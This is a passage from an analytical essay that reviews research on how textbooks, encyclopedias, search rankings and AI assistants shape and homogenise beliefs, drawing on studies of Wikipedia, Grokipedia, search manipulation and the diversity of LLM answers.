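The Soviet Union went much further than these reforms. In 1938 it published the *History of the All-Union Communist Party (Bolsheviks): Short Course*, which Stalin edited heavily and partly wrote. The Party's leaders made it the authoritative account to end the confusion that competing histories had caused. By Stalin's death in 1953, publishers had printed more than 40 million copies in dozens of languages, and students and Party members across the country had studied it. According to the book, many of the revolutionaries whom Stalin had executed had long been traitors.

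The Party dropped the book after Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, but schools kept teaching a single approved history. By 1988, under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, newspapers were contradicting the textbooks so much that the authorities cancelled that year's school history examinations. The government newspaper Izvestia accused those responsible for the old account of poisoning children's minds with lies.

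For half a century, Soviet pupils gave examiners much the same answers, but it is hard to know how many believed them. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misstate their wants or opinions because of social pressure. When many people do this, each of them keeps quiet because everyone else seems to agree.

*Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran's article on the East European revolutions, uses an imaginary society of ten people to show how fragile such agreement can be. Each person will oppose the government openly once a certain percentage of the society already does. The percentages are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person protests alone, which makes 10 percent, and nobody else joins. Now suppose that after a bad week, one of the people who needed 20 percent needs only 10. She joins, which makes 20 percent, so the next person joins, and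 so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Only one person's feelings have changed, but an observer counting public opinions beforehand would have counted nine of the ten as loyal.

Many pupils probably believed the official history sincerely. Its collapse doesn't prove that they had secretly rejected it, since the authorities themselves cancelled the examinations. Kuran also argued, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), that concealing doubts can eventually lead to belief, because people who never hear an objection may stop thinking of one.

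The Peking University students may have hidden their opinions too. Fear of the government alone wouldn't explain the results, because students who had used the old books lived under the same government, but the new books may have taught students what they ought to say. Cantoni and colleagues kept the survey confidential and avoided taboo subjects, and 65 percent of students rated their trust in local government at 3 or below. The effects were no larger among more cautious students, who should have been more inclined to give the approved answer. These checks make concealment less likely, but the survey still asked each student for a direct answer.

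### What carries over to assistants

Pupils take exams on their textbooks, whereas people who use an assistant aren't tested on its answers. The Taiwanese study suggests that this difference matters a lot, since the book changed only the pupils who had probably studied it hardest. The Chinese study suggests that it matters less. Science students took a much less important politics test than humanities students did, yet the new books raised their trust in the government by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 for humanities students. But even the science students had to learn the material, and someone who asks an assistant about a tariff doesn't have to remember the answer.

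Assistants also lack the textbook's fixed order and constant repetition. A ministry can make sure that every pupil reads the chapter on the rule of law, while an assistant mostly answers what people ask. But people can keep using an assistant all their lives. The Taiwanese who had used the old books changed their minds in their twenties without a new textbook, which suggests that what people encounter after leaving school can undo what they learned there.

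Users of an AI assistant also don't answer to an examiner. If they doubt an answer, they can say so or close the window without losing marks. Their agreement is therefore more likely to be sincere than agreement on an exam paper, at least where they don't expect an employer or a government to read the conversation.

Two findings seem likely to apply to AI assistants. Changing the content of a widely used source can change people's beliefs even when they know who wrote it and can easily look elsewhere, as the Peking University students could. The effect can also stay close to the subject, as it did with evolution and religion, without changing a person's whole outlook.

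If a company released a new model in some countries a few months before others, researchers could compare users' beliefs in the two groups, much as Cantoni and colleagues compared provinces. To learn whether sharing an assistant makes people's beliefs more alike, they would also need a group that used several different assistants, or none.

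## What encyclopedias did to their readers' beliefs and citations

People consult an encyclopedia by choice and one question at a time, much as they do an AI assistant, so the encyclopedia's effects are harder to isolate than a textbook's. Two experiments addressed this problem by publishing a randomly chosen set of Wikipedia articles and withholding others, then examining what chemists and judges later wrote. There is much less evidence about what ordinary readers came to believe.

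### Dissent inside the *Encyclopédie*

Denis Diderot and the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert began publishing the French *Encyclopédie* in 1751, and it grew to about 74,000 articles by more than 150 contributors. Its publisher was one of the king's official printers and didn't want trouble. *How Diderot's Encyclopedia Challenged the King* (Curran, 2019) explains that the publisher had little reason to expect any, since the best-known French Catholic dictionaries tended to support traditional ideas.

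The editors wanted to publish their own opinions, but had to get them past the censors, who shut the work down twice. They tended to commission orthodox articles on subjects where a censor would look first, such as "Atheist", "Baptism" and "Christ", and put their own opinions in obscure ones. For example, an entry on a Central Asian plant that supposedly grew a lamb on its stem turns into a lesson about demanding more witnesses for more extraordinary claims, and nearly all readers would have thought of miracles.

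Cross-references let the Encyclopédie's editors undercut an orthodox article without changing a word of it. About a third of the articles had at least one cross-reference, and the whole work had almost 62,000. The article on the Cordeliers, an order of Franciscan friars, praises their piety and then sends the reader to "Hood", where Diderot tells an invented story about a century-long war within the order over how wide its hoods should be. "Cannibals" refers the reader to "Altar", "Communion" and "Eucharist", suggesting that taking communion resembles cannibalism.

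Diderot openly described the method in his 1755 article "Encyclopédie". He wrote that an article on an absurd but respected belief should treat it respectfully and refer readers to other articles that gave good grounds for the opposite view. The Académie de Versailles' *Les renvois dans l’Encyclopédie* reprints a passage in which he says that he dislikes using jokes often, because later generations would miss the allusions, and that he would rather tell the truth directly.

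These examples are famous partly because they are entertaining, and *Humanism, l'Esprit Philosophique, and the Encyclopédie* warns that scholars faced with 18,000 pages usually judge the whole work by a few well-known articles, which give a very partial picture of it. Still, the examples show that an authoritative work can carry dissent, so people who consult the same source don't necessarily get the same message. But the dissent in the cross-references reached only readers who followed them. Someone who read only the article on the Cordeliers would have found nothing but praise. If Google's AI Overviews are typical, few people follow the equivalent links in AI answers today.

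It is much harder to establish whether the *Encyclopédie* changed its readers' minds, because nobody surveyed them. Curran thinks it played a significant role in weakening the assumptions behind absolute monarchy. *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2015) used lists of subscribers to a cheaper edition from the late 1770s. French cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once industrialization began, but not before.

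Squicciarini and Voigtländer used subscriptions as a sign of how many knowledgeable people with an interest in science and technology lived in a city. They didn't conclude that the books caused this growth. Someone willing to pay for dozens of volumes was probably curious already. The subscription lists show where such people lived and suggest that they helped their cities industrialize, but the lists don't show how reading the *Encyclopédie* affected anyone's opinion of the Church or the king.

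### Chemistry articles on Wikipedia

Only about one scientific paper in 10,000 cites Wikipedia, which could mean that scientists don't use it or that they don't like to admit using it. Comparing Wikipedia's wording with that of later papers doesn't settle the question, because a breakthrough can lead to both a Wikipedia article and many new papers.

To separate the two, Thompson and Hanley (*Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*) commissioned articles that wouldn't otherwise have existed. They collected topics from textbooks and course lists at leading universities, and chemistry PhD students checked which ones Wikipedia lacked. It covered 93 percent of the advanced undergraduate topics but only 47 percent of the master's-level ones. The students wrote 43 short articles on missing graduate-level topics, for $100 each. In January 2015, Thompson and Hanley put a randomly chosen half on Wikipedia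 and held back the rest.

They compared all 43 articles with papers in 50 chemistry journals, using papers from the six months before the upload and from a six-month period starting about three months after it. For each text they made a list of how often every word appeared, giving rare words more weight. If *a* and *b* are the lists for two texts, their similarity is

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

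The top of the fraction multiplies the two texts' scores for each word and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for length. Texts with no words in common score 0 percent, and texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 100 percent.

The average similarity score was only about 1.5 percent, because most chemistry papers have little to do with any particular article. Over time, similarity fell slightly for the articles held back, as chemists moved on to other topics and terms, but rose slightly for the published articles. The difference between these changes was 0.033 percentage points, or about 2 percent of the starting level. The effect was concentrated in papers that were already close to the article's subject. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each published article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. This figure is rough, because they calculated that 41 papers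 from one publisher, Elsevier, were affected and scaled this up by assuming that other publishers' journals responded in the same way.

These results come from the latest version of Thompson and Hanley's paper, revised in August 2019. In the 2017 version, they reported that Wikipedia influenced one in every 300 words of related papers. They changed this to about one in 830 in an intermediate draft, and the latest version has no such figure. Their conclusion about who benefits also changed. In 2017, scientists with the least access to journals seemed to gain the most, but in the latest version the effect is strongest in the richest countries and undetectable in the poorest.

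The effect was clearest in the introductions of papers, where chemists relate their work to the rest of the field, and weaker in the methods sections. Wikipedia may therefore have changed how chemists described their subject more than what they did in the laboratory. However, papers published within nine months of the upload probably reported experiments planned beforehand.

Thompson and Hanley also looked at the research papers that the new Wikipedia articles cited. Papers cited in the published articles received 91 percent more citations than those cited in the articles held back. But this figure depends on the statistical method, and a simpler calculation showed no clear difference. In the intermediate draft, they called the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. They also found that extra views of a Wikipedia article were associated with a larger gain in citations for papers that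 were already cited often. If that pattern is real, Wikipedia widens the lead of already prominent papers.

A second set of articles, on econometrics, got only about 100 views each a month, too few to reveal any effect. The chemistry articles each got more than 4,400.

Thompson and Hanley measured how similar papers became to Wikipedia, so their result is good evidence of a common shift in wording. They didn't test whether the papers also became more similar to one another. Some convergence seems likely, if chemists who would have introduced a reaction in different ways borrowed the same description.

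### Irish judges and the cases they cite

Law is a harder test, because judges are supposed to rely on expert sources. In Ireland, as in England and the United States, lower courts must follow the decisions of higher ones, and judges cite earlier cases to explain their reasoning. Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases when Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) began the experiment reported in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*.

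Law students and staff at Maynooth University wrote articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. Researchers had paired each decision with another from the same year and area of law that judges had cited about as often. They randomly chose one decision from each pair and put its article on Wikipedia, publishing 77 articles in all, most of them in May 2020. They then counted how often judges cited all 154 decisions until the end of that year.

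| Citations counted | Extra citations per published case per month | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All three courts | +0.122 | 0.074 |
| High Court | +0.129 | below 0.001 |
| Court of Appeal | −0.003 | 0.885 |
| Supreme Court | −0.005 | 0.931 |
| High Court, as support for the decision | +0.017 | 0.043 |
| High Court, as general legal background | +0.108 | below 0.001 |
| High Court, as a case that doesn't apply | +0.001 | 0.111 |

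The increase across all courts was 23 percent of the earlier average, but the evidence for it is weak by the usual standards. The increase in the High Court was 66 percent, and the evidence is much stronger. High Court judges have to establish the facts as well as apply the law, and they had one assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the higher courts. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people short of time are more likely to use Wikipedia.

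Judgments also echoed the wording of the published articles more than that of the unpublished ones, even when the researchers excluded passages that the articles quoted from the cases. This suggests that someone, perhaps a judge, a judge's assistant or a lawyer whose arguments the judge repeated, was reading the articles and not just using them to find the original decisions. Thompson and colleagues think at least some of the effect came from judges' offices, because Wikipedia increased citations that supported the judge's decision but not citations of cases that the judge thought didn't apply. They would have expected lawyers on opposing sides to increase both.

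That argument is weaker than it looks. Before the experiment, judges had cited the average case 3.0 times to support a decision and 0.42 times to say that it didn't apply. If Wikipedia had raised both by the same percentage, the number of supporting citations would still have gone up by about seven times as much.

More than four-fifths of the extra High Court citations were for general legal background, so they are weak evidence about whether judges reached different conclusions. Suppose a judge has to decide whether someone has brought a claim too late, and five Supreme Court decisions all state the same rule. If only one of them has a Wikipedia article, the judge may cite that one, but the claim will succeed or fail as it would have anyway. The choice could affect the result if the decisions stated the rule slightly differently. This experiment compared only citations and wording, so researchers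 would need to compare who won to find out how often this happens.

Concentrated attention can still matter over time, because lawyers often find precedents by reading recent judgments. A case that gains a few citations now may gain more later, while an equally useful one goes unnoticed. But part of the advantage must come from some decisions having no Wikipedia article, since none would have stood out if all 154 had had one.

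### One encyclopedia in many languages

Volunteers write each language edition of Wikipedia separately, and the editions overlap little. In *The Tower of Babel Meets Web 2.0* (2010), Brent Hecht and Darren Gergle compared 25 editions and found that roughly three-quarters of the subjects had an article in only one language. Even when two editions covered the same subject, their articles often linked to different subjects, which suggests that the writers thought different things were relevant.

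More recently, Farhan Samir and colleagues (2024) compared about 2,700 biographies of LGBT people fact by fact in the English, French and Russian editions. The articles differed a great deal in which facts they included, and the Russian edition was more likely to highlight facts that reflected badly on the person.

So Wikipedia's language editions can differ a lot while each reader sees little of that variety, since few people look up the same subject in several languages. The variety also isn't always good. According to a 2021 report by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, a group of administrators gave the Croatian edition a strong nationalist slant for most of the 2010s. Readers could have noticed the slant by checking the Serbian edition, since the two languages are very similar, but they would have needed a reason to look. An assistant that uses one model for every language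 could remove some of this variety, both good and bad.

### Britannica and Wikipedia

Wikipedia largely replaced the expert-written *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The best-known comparison of their accuracy, published in the journal *Nature* in 2005, found an average of about four inaccuracies per science article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. But these averages don't show whether the two works made the same mistakes.

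Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu (2018) compared the political slant of Wikipedia and Britannica in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* They took nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects in American politics and counted phrases that one party's members of Congress used more than the other's, such as "death tax", which is what many Republicans call the tax on inherited estates. Wikipedia's articles leaned further toward the Democrats than Britannica's did, and were further from neutral overall. The difference almost disappeared when measured per word, because Wikipedia's longer articles contain more of these phrases. It was also smaller for articles that volunteers had revised more often.

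In an earlier study of 28,000 Wikipedia articles, Greenstein and Zhu found that political coverage leaned Democratic at first and became more balanced over about ten years. The average moved mainly because people added new articles that leaned the other way, rather than because revision made existing articles neutral. Most articles kept much of their original slant, so someone who looked up one subject could still have got a slanted account of it, even when the collection as a whole was fairly balanced.

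Both studies measured the articles' language, not its effect on readers. The method also counts a phrase as partisan whether the article adopts it or just explains who uses it.

### Grokipedia as a rival

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model, to counter what Musk saw as Wikipedia's political bias. Grokipedia should be a good test of whether a rival reference work adds diversity, since Musk wanted it to differ from Wikipedia.

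Much of Grokipedia is nearly the same as Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a Cornell Tech study, compared 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the entire site, with Wikipedia's. The articles were downloaded within days of Grokipedia's launch. The Wikipedian's *The World According to Grok* reports that slightly more than half were near-copies, and that even those Grok had changed substantially were more than 75 percent similar to Wikipedia's, though often much longer. It also reports that the substantial changes were concentrated in subjects Wikipedia lists as controversial.

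*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared the most-edited Wikipedia articles, which are more likely to be about disputed subjects, with their Grokipedia counterparts. The research eventually covered nearly 18,000 pairs of articles. Many Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, but a substantial minority differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning (Trinity College Dublin, *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study*, 2026). Grokipedia's articles were also longer and harder to read, and they cited fewer sources (Dolan, *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources*, 2026).

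In March, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost (2026), reviewed another comparison, which focused on the opening sections of articles. Grokipedia's framing broadly followed Wikipedia's there too, but on some topics it used noticeably more or less praise or language about conflict.

Grokipedia therefore adds the most variety on contested subjects, where readers could easily have found another opinion, and little on obscure ones, where a second opinion is hardest to find. If Wikipedia gives the wrong date for a minor treaty and Grokipedia has copied the article, a reader who checks one against the other will become more confident in the wrong date.

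Where Grokipedia does differ from Wikipedia, the extra variety isn't necessarily useful. The Cornell Tech researchers found that it cited "generally unreliable" sources nearly 90 percent more often than Wikipedia did, including 42 citations of the neo-Nazi site Stormfront. Wikipedia's volunteers decided which sources count as unreliable, so a critic who thinks their standards are politically biased won't accept all of this comparison, but Stormfront is clearly unreliable.

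A rival encyclopedia also can diversify what people read only if it attracts readers. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, a comparison by the marketing company Ahrefs, put Wikipedia's traffic at 1,615 times Grokipedia's. Wikipedia is losing readers to AI tools (Gildersleve, 2025, *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future*), but those tools got much of their information from Wikipedia.

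## What search rankings did to attention and opinion

Most people who read Wikipedia arrive from a search engine. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) cites industry estimates of 70 to 80 percent. Search engines rank competing sources, and people mostly click near the top. In the early 2000s, many researchers feared that this would concentrate attention on a few sites that were already popular.

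### The rank-and-visit loop

Google's original ranking method, PageRank, scores a web page by the links that point to it, and gives more weight to links from pages that themselves score highly. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, described how this could reinforce a page's popularity. A high rank brings a page visitors, and some of them link to it from their own websites, which raises its rank further. A new page has few links even if it is good, so it ranks low and hardly anyone finds it or links to it.

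Cho and Roy downloaded the pages of 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted the links to 7.8 million pages. The 20 percent of pages with the most links at the start gained more than 70 percent of the new links, while the bottom 60 percent gained almost none. The loop would produce this pattern, but so would people who never searched and only followed links, because they also come across well-linked pages more often. Cho and Roy could not rerun the web without search engines, so they compared two mathematical models.

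In one model, people only follow links, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity, *P*, which is the share of web users who like it. In the other, everyone uses a single search engine that ranks pages purely by popularity. Data from the search engine AltaVista suggested that clicks on a result are proportional to its rank raised to the power −3/2, so the top result gets about 2.8 times as many clicks as the next one. A page's rank was roughly proportional to *P* raised to the power −3/2. Visits in the search model are therefore proportional to *P* raised to the power 9/4.

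Suppose 90 percent of users like one page and 10 percent like another. The popular page gets 9 times as many visits if people only follow links, and about 140 times as many if they only search. Cho and Roy also considered an excellent new page that only one user in 100 million liked at first. It took 66 times as long to become popular in the search model as in the link-following one.

### Why varied queries weaken the loop

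In the search model, everyone looks at the same list forever. Cho and Roy acknowledged that this was unrealistic for search in general, and suggested thinking of the model as describing the pages that match one query, such as "XML".

Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) checked the prediction against real traffic in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*. They took link counts for 28,164 sites from Yahoo and traffic figures from Alexa, a company that recorded the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar. The table compares a site with one with a tenth as many links.

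| Assumption or finding | How many times as much traffic the better-linked site gets |
|---|---|
| People only follow links | 10 |
| People only search, using Fortunato and colleagues' estimates | about 63 |
| People only search, using Cho and Roy's estimates | about 178 |
| Actual traffic, over much of the range | about 6 |

Traffic was therefore less concentrated than the loop would make it, and even less than it would be if nobody used a search engine. Fortunato and colleagues say this is because people search for different things, and most queries match only a tiny part of the web.

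Imagine four websites about guitars. The search engine always lists them in the order A, B, C, D, because A has the most links and D the fewest. Everyone clicks the top result. If 100 people search for "guitar", A gets all 100 visits. Now suppose their queries vary.

| Query | People | Sites that match | Site they visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| guitar | 40 | A, B, C, D | A |
| left-handed guitar | 20 | B, D | B |
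| guitar repair | 20 | C, D | C |
| baroque guitar | 20 | D | D |

Site A's share falls from 100 to 40 percent, although the ranking is just as biased as before. Each person still visits one site, so individual diversity hasn't changed, but collective diversity has risen from one site to four.

Fortunato and colleagues closely reproduced the actual traffic by simulating 4.5 million queries with a realistic range of matching pages. But their data had weaknesses. People who installed the toolbar may have differed from other web users, and the traffic figures covered whole sites while the link counts covered only their main pages. Another possible explanation they mention is that people may not bother to link to a site that is easy to find by searching.

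The result also describes the web as a whole, but when millions of people type nearly the same query, such as whether a new vaccine is safe, their queries do little to offset the ranking.

### Luck and visible popularity

With a loop like this, which page ends up on top can also depend partly on luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this with songs. They let 14,341 people listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw no information about other people's choices. The researchers split the rest into eight separate "worlds", in effect running the same market eight times, and showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

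When people could see the counts, the most popular songs took a larger share of downloads, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects grew when the researchers made the counts more prominent by listing songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but how the other songs did depended a lot on luck. One song that ranked 26th out of 48 among people who saw no counts came first in one world and 40th in another.

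So a shared ranking made downloads more similar within each world and made the worlds differ from one another. Two countries that each relied on their own search engine could come to differ in the same way.

In a later experiment with 12,207 people, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking of songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered. A false ranking of factual sources might last longer, because readers often can't tell whether an article about tariffs is accurate, whereas listeners can tell within minutes whether they like a song.

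### Did online search narrow what scholars cite?

Scholars cite the works they rely on, so their citations provide a record of what they consulted going back more than a century. In 2008 the sociologist James Evans reported that as more journals went online, researchers cited newer papers and concentrated their citations on fewer of them. He suspected that leafing through printed volumes had shown researchers work they weren't looking for, while searching online led them quickly to whatever their colleagues already cited.

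*The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that citations had become less concentrated and that the share of papers nobody cites had fallen.

Some of this conflict comes from how researchers treat uncited papers. Researchers who work from reference lists see only papers that somebody cited, while those who start with everything published in a given year also count the uncited ones. Suppose scholars cite ten papers 20 times in total.

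| Period | Citations to each of the ten papers | Share going to the most-cited paper | Share going to the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20% | 100% |
| Later | 6, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 30% | 75% |

Citations became more concentrated among papers with at least one citation, where the distribution went from perfectly even to quite uneven, but less concentrated among all ten papers, because the top five lost a quarter of the citations.

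Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, again found in real data that citations were becoming less concentrated, mainly because fewer papers go uncited. They attribute that to the growing importance of Asia and Europe in science, which has little to do with how people search.

Evans studied how online access affected citation, whereas Larivière and colleagues measured the overall trend. If the growth of science alone would have cut the top five's share from 100 to 70 percent, but online searching kept it at 75, both would be right. The long-run figures are good evidence that scholars' attention as a whole hasn't narrowed, but they can't show whether it would have spread further without search engines.

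### Rankings and opinion

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India to test whether the order of search results can change minds. Participants said which of two candidates they preferred, used a mock search engine, and then answered again. Some saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, others saw pages favouring the other, and a control group saw a mixture. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), they reported that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20 percent or more, and that the bias could be hidden so that people showed no awareness of it.

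Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment and got a shift of 39.0 percent. Warning people about the bias reduced the effect. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, tested topics other than elections. The shifts were 25.0 percent on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9 percent on fracking and 17.8 percent on whether people are born gay.

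These percentages are easy to misread as shares of the whole group. In the AI experiment, 124 of the 246 people who saw biased results chose the favoured view beforehand, and 155 chose it afterwards. That is a 25 percent increase, but the extra 31 people make up only about an eighth of the group. Epstein and Li had excluded anyone with strong beliefs on the subject, sorted all 30 results from one extreme to the other, and asked for opinions again as soon as people finished searching. An ordinary ranking would probably have a smaller effect on ordinary users. Epstein led all of these experiments, so replications by independent researchers would be especially useful.

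Epstein and Li weren't testing for convergence, but their figures also make it possible to check for it. In the AI and fracking experiments, the standard deviation of opinion rose in all six groups, including those that saw alternating results. Among people who saw the anti-AI pages first, for instance, it rose from 2.4 to 3.0 on an 11-point scale, even as the average moved 1.6 points against AI. The biased ranking moved the average but left people further apart. Since they had started without strong views, reading almost anything could give some of them one, and it wasn't always the view at the top of the page.

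### What people click and what they type

Google rarely shows anyone a list that lopsided. Robertson, Green and colleagues recorded the results it showed people around the American elections of 2018 and 2020. Their study first appeared in 2022 as *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, and *Nature* published it in 2023. Volunteers installed a browser extension that logged their search results, the results they clicked and the other sites they visited. Northeastern University, where several of the researchers worked, reports 275 volunteers in 2018 and 418 in 2020.

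People's politics were only weakly and inconsistently related to how partisan their search results were, but more consistently related to which results they followed. On the whole, they chose more partisan and less reliable news than Google had shown them. *'Strong' Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude* (Hendrix, 2022) reports that unreliable sites made up 2.1 percent of the news in people's results in 2018 and 3.6 percent of the news they visited. In 2020 the figures were 0.77 and 2.1 percent.

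In this case, the search results were more uniform than what users did with them, as predicted by people who think readers take only what fits their existing views. But Robertson and colleagues scored whole news sites, based partly on whether Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter, so a neutral report on a partisan site would count as partisan. The logs also don't record what anyone believed after reading.

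Users also influence their results by what they type. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. When participants wrote queries on subjects such as caffeine or crime, 9 to 34 percent of the queries leaned toward one side, depending on the subject. The lean tended to match the person's existing belief, but only weakly (correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match). Few people seem to have done this on purpose. In a similar study about food and drink, 8 percent said they had worded their query to confirm what they thought.

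Leung and Urminsky then told people what to search for. Those who searched Google for "Nuclear energy is good" became 1.39 standard deviations more favourable to it than those who searched for "Nuclear energy is bad". When other participants read ChatGPT's answers to the same two phrases, the gap was 0.50, perhaps because each answer also mentioned the opposing view. But on whether crime would rise or fall, the gap was larger with ChatGPT (0.53) than with Google (0.29).

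Few people type searches that one-sided. In a more realistic study, 751 people looked up the health effects of caffeine, half using their own words and half searching for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Two people whose opinions started one point apart ended, on average, 0.64 points apart if they used their own words and 0.55 points apart if they used the broad phrase.

Narrow queries therefore preserved some disagreement, but people who chose their own words still seem to have moved closer together. Some of that shift is probably due to random variation in people's ratings, which tends to make extreme ratings less extreme the second time. The difference between 0.64 and 0.55 is easier to trust because this variation affected both groups, though the evidence for it is modest (p = 0.029).

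Search engines and chatbots could correct for narrow queries themselves. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer it could, and the other covered several perspectives. People who got the broader answer had a more positive view of ageing afterwards (3.98 compared with 3.40) and found the answer just as useful and relevant. This difference in averages shows that broader answers can change minds, but not that they make people's opinions more alike or more accurate.

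Other research suggests that what people can find matters more than their motives for searching. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, searching reduced belief in a false claim about Korean residents of Japan, most of all among likely believers whom the researchers had told to look for confirmation. It also made people feel more hostile to Koreans. But *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that people who searched to check a news story were more likely to believe it, whether or not it was true. In the first of its studies, searching raised belief in true stories by 7.2 percentage points and in false or misleading ones by 5.7. Accurate pages about an old rumour have had time to accumulate, whereas a search for a false story published yesterday may turn up mostly copies of it.

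### When one answer replaces the list

All of this research assumes that people choose among links, which they do less and less. SparkToro estimates that as many as 68 percent of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to another website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. AI Overviews are one reason. In the browsing data behind *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, people clicked less when they saw an Overview, and they stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of such pages, compared with 16 percent of pages without one.

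Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested experimentally how Overviews affect clicks. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans used a browser extension that hid the Overviews from a randomly chosen group and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Overviews came up in about 42 percent of searches. In those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the Overview was hidden and 0.38 when they could see it, a drop of 38 percent. People who could see Overviews didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more often. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the drop at 39.8 percent and add that links inside the Overviews received only about 8 percent of all clicks. People who never saw an Overview were just as satisfied with their searches as those who did.

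A fall in clicks doesn't necessarily concentrate the remaining ones on fewer sites. Agarwal and Sen found that the top three results, which the rank-and-visit loop favours, lost the most. Shi and colleagues found that, compared with Google, ChatGPT sends a smaller share of its referrals to sites that depend on advertising and a larger share to reference and technical sites.

Overviews also reduce visits to Wikipedia. They became standard in the United States in May 2024 but reached the European Union only in 2025, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared search traffic to about half a million English articles with traffic to the same articles in German and French. The English articles lost about 5 percent, or roughly 100 million visits a month. The effect on American readers was probably larger, since they account for only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic. But Overviews often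 cite Wikipedia, so many of the missing visitors may have read a summary of the article without its footnotes or its coverage of disagreements.

People using a list of links typed different queries and then picked different results, and both kept their reading varied. A written answer leaves the queries as varied but removes most of the picking. In Robertson and colleagues' data, picking made people's news more partisan than their search results, so losing it could make their reading more alike. Varied queries also protect people less from errors when one model answers them all. In the guitar example, a mistake on site C misleads the 20 people who asked about repairs. An assistant that answers all four queries and generally tends to recommend buying a new instrument could mislead all 100.

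*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) provides some direct evidence on opinion, from an experiment that predates ChatGPT. Some participants saw a biased list of search results about two candidates, and others saw a biased list with a single answer in a box above it. Preferences shifted by 44.1 percent with the list alone and 48.7 percent with the box, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who saw the box opened 3.35 results on average instead of 4.25, so their preferences shifted about as much after they looked at a fifth fewer pages. Because the box and the list favoured the same candidate, the experiment can't show which of them people would have followed if they had favoured different candidates.

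## Do the leading assistants give the same answers?

An assistant gives one answer where a search engine gives a list, but people can still get different information from one another if they word their questions differently or use different assistants. The variety depends on how many different claims a single model makes about a subject and how much different models' claims overlap.

### How many different claims one model makes

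In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 systems from four families: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT. They asked about 155 topics in 200 ways, such as "write me an essay about" the topic. Some topics were general, such as nuclear weapons, and most of the rest were people and events from 12 countries, such as Marine Le Pen and the Falklands War. The 2026 version of the study covers 1.7 million responses.

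A language model split these responses into about 70 million single claims. The researchers grouped two claims together if another model judged that each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" would go in one group. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" would go in a different group because it includes the month. Because this rule is strict, there are thousands of groups.

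Simply counting the groups would give a claim that turned up once as much weight as one that turned up in every answer. Wright and colleagues instead used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different places. If *pᵢ* is group *i*'s share of all the claims, the score is

*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

The part in brackets is the entropy, which is highest when every claim is equally common. The score is the exponential of the entropy, which gives an effective number of claims. Suppose a model makes four claims about a famine, each a quarter of the time. The entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the score is 4. If one claim makes up 85 percent of the total and the other three 5 percent each, the entropy falls to about 0.59 and the score to about 1.8. The model still makes four claims, but its output is less varied than if it made only two, equally often.

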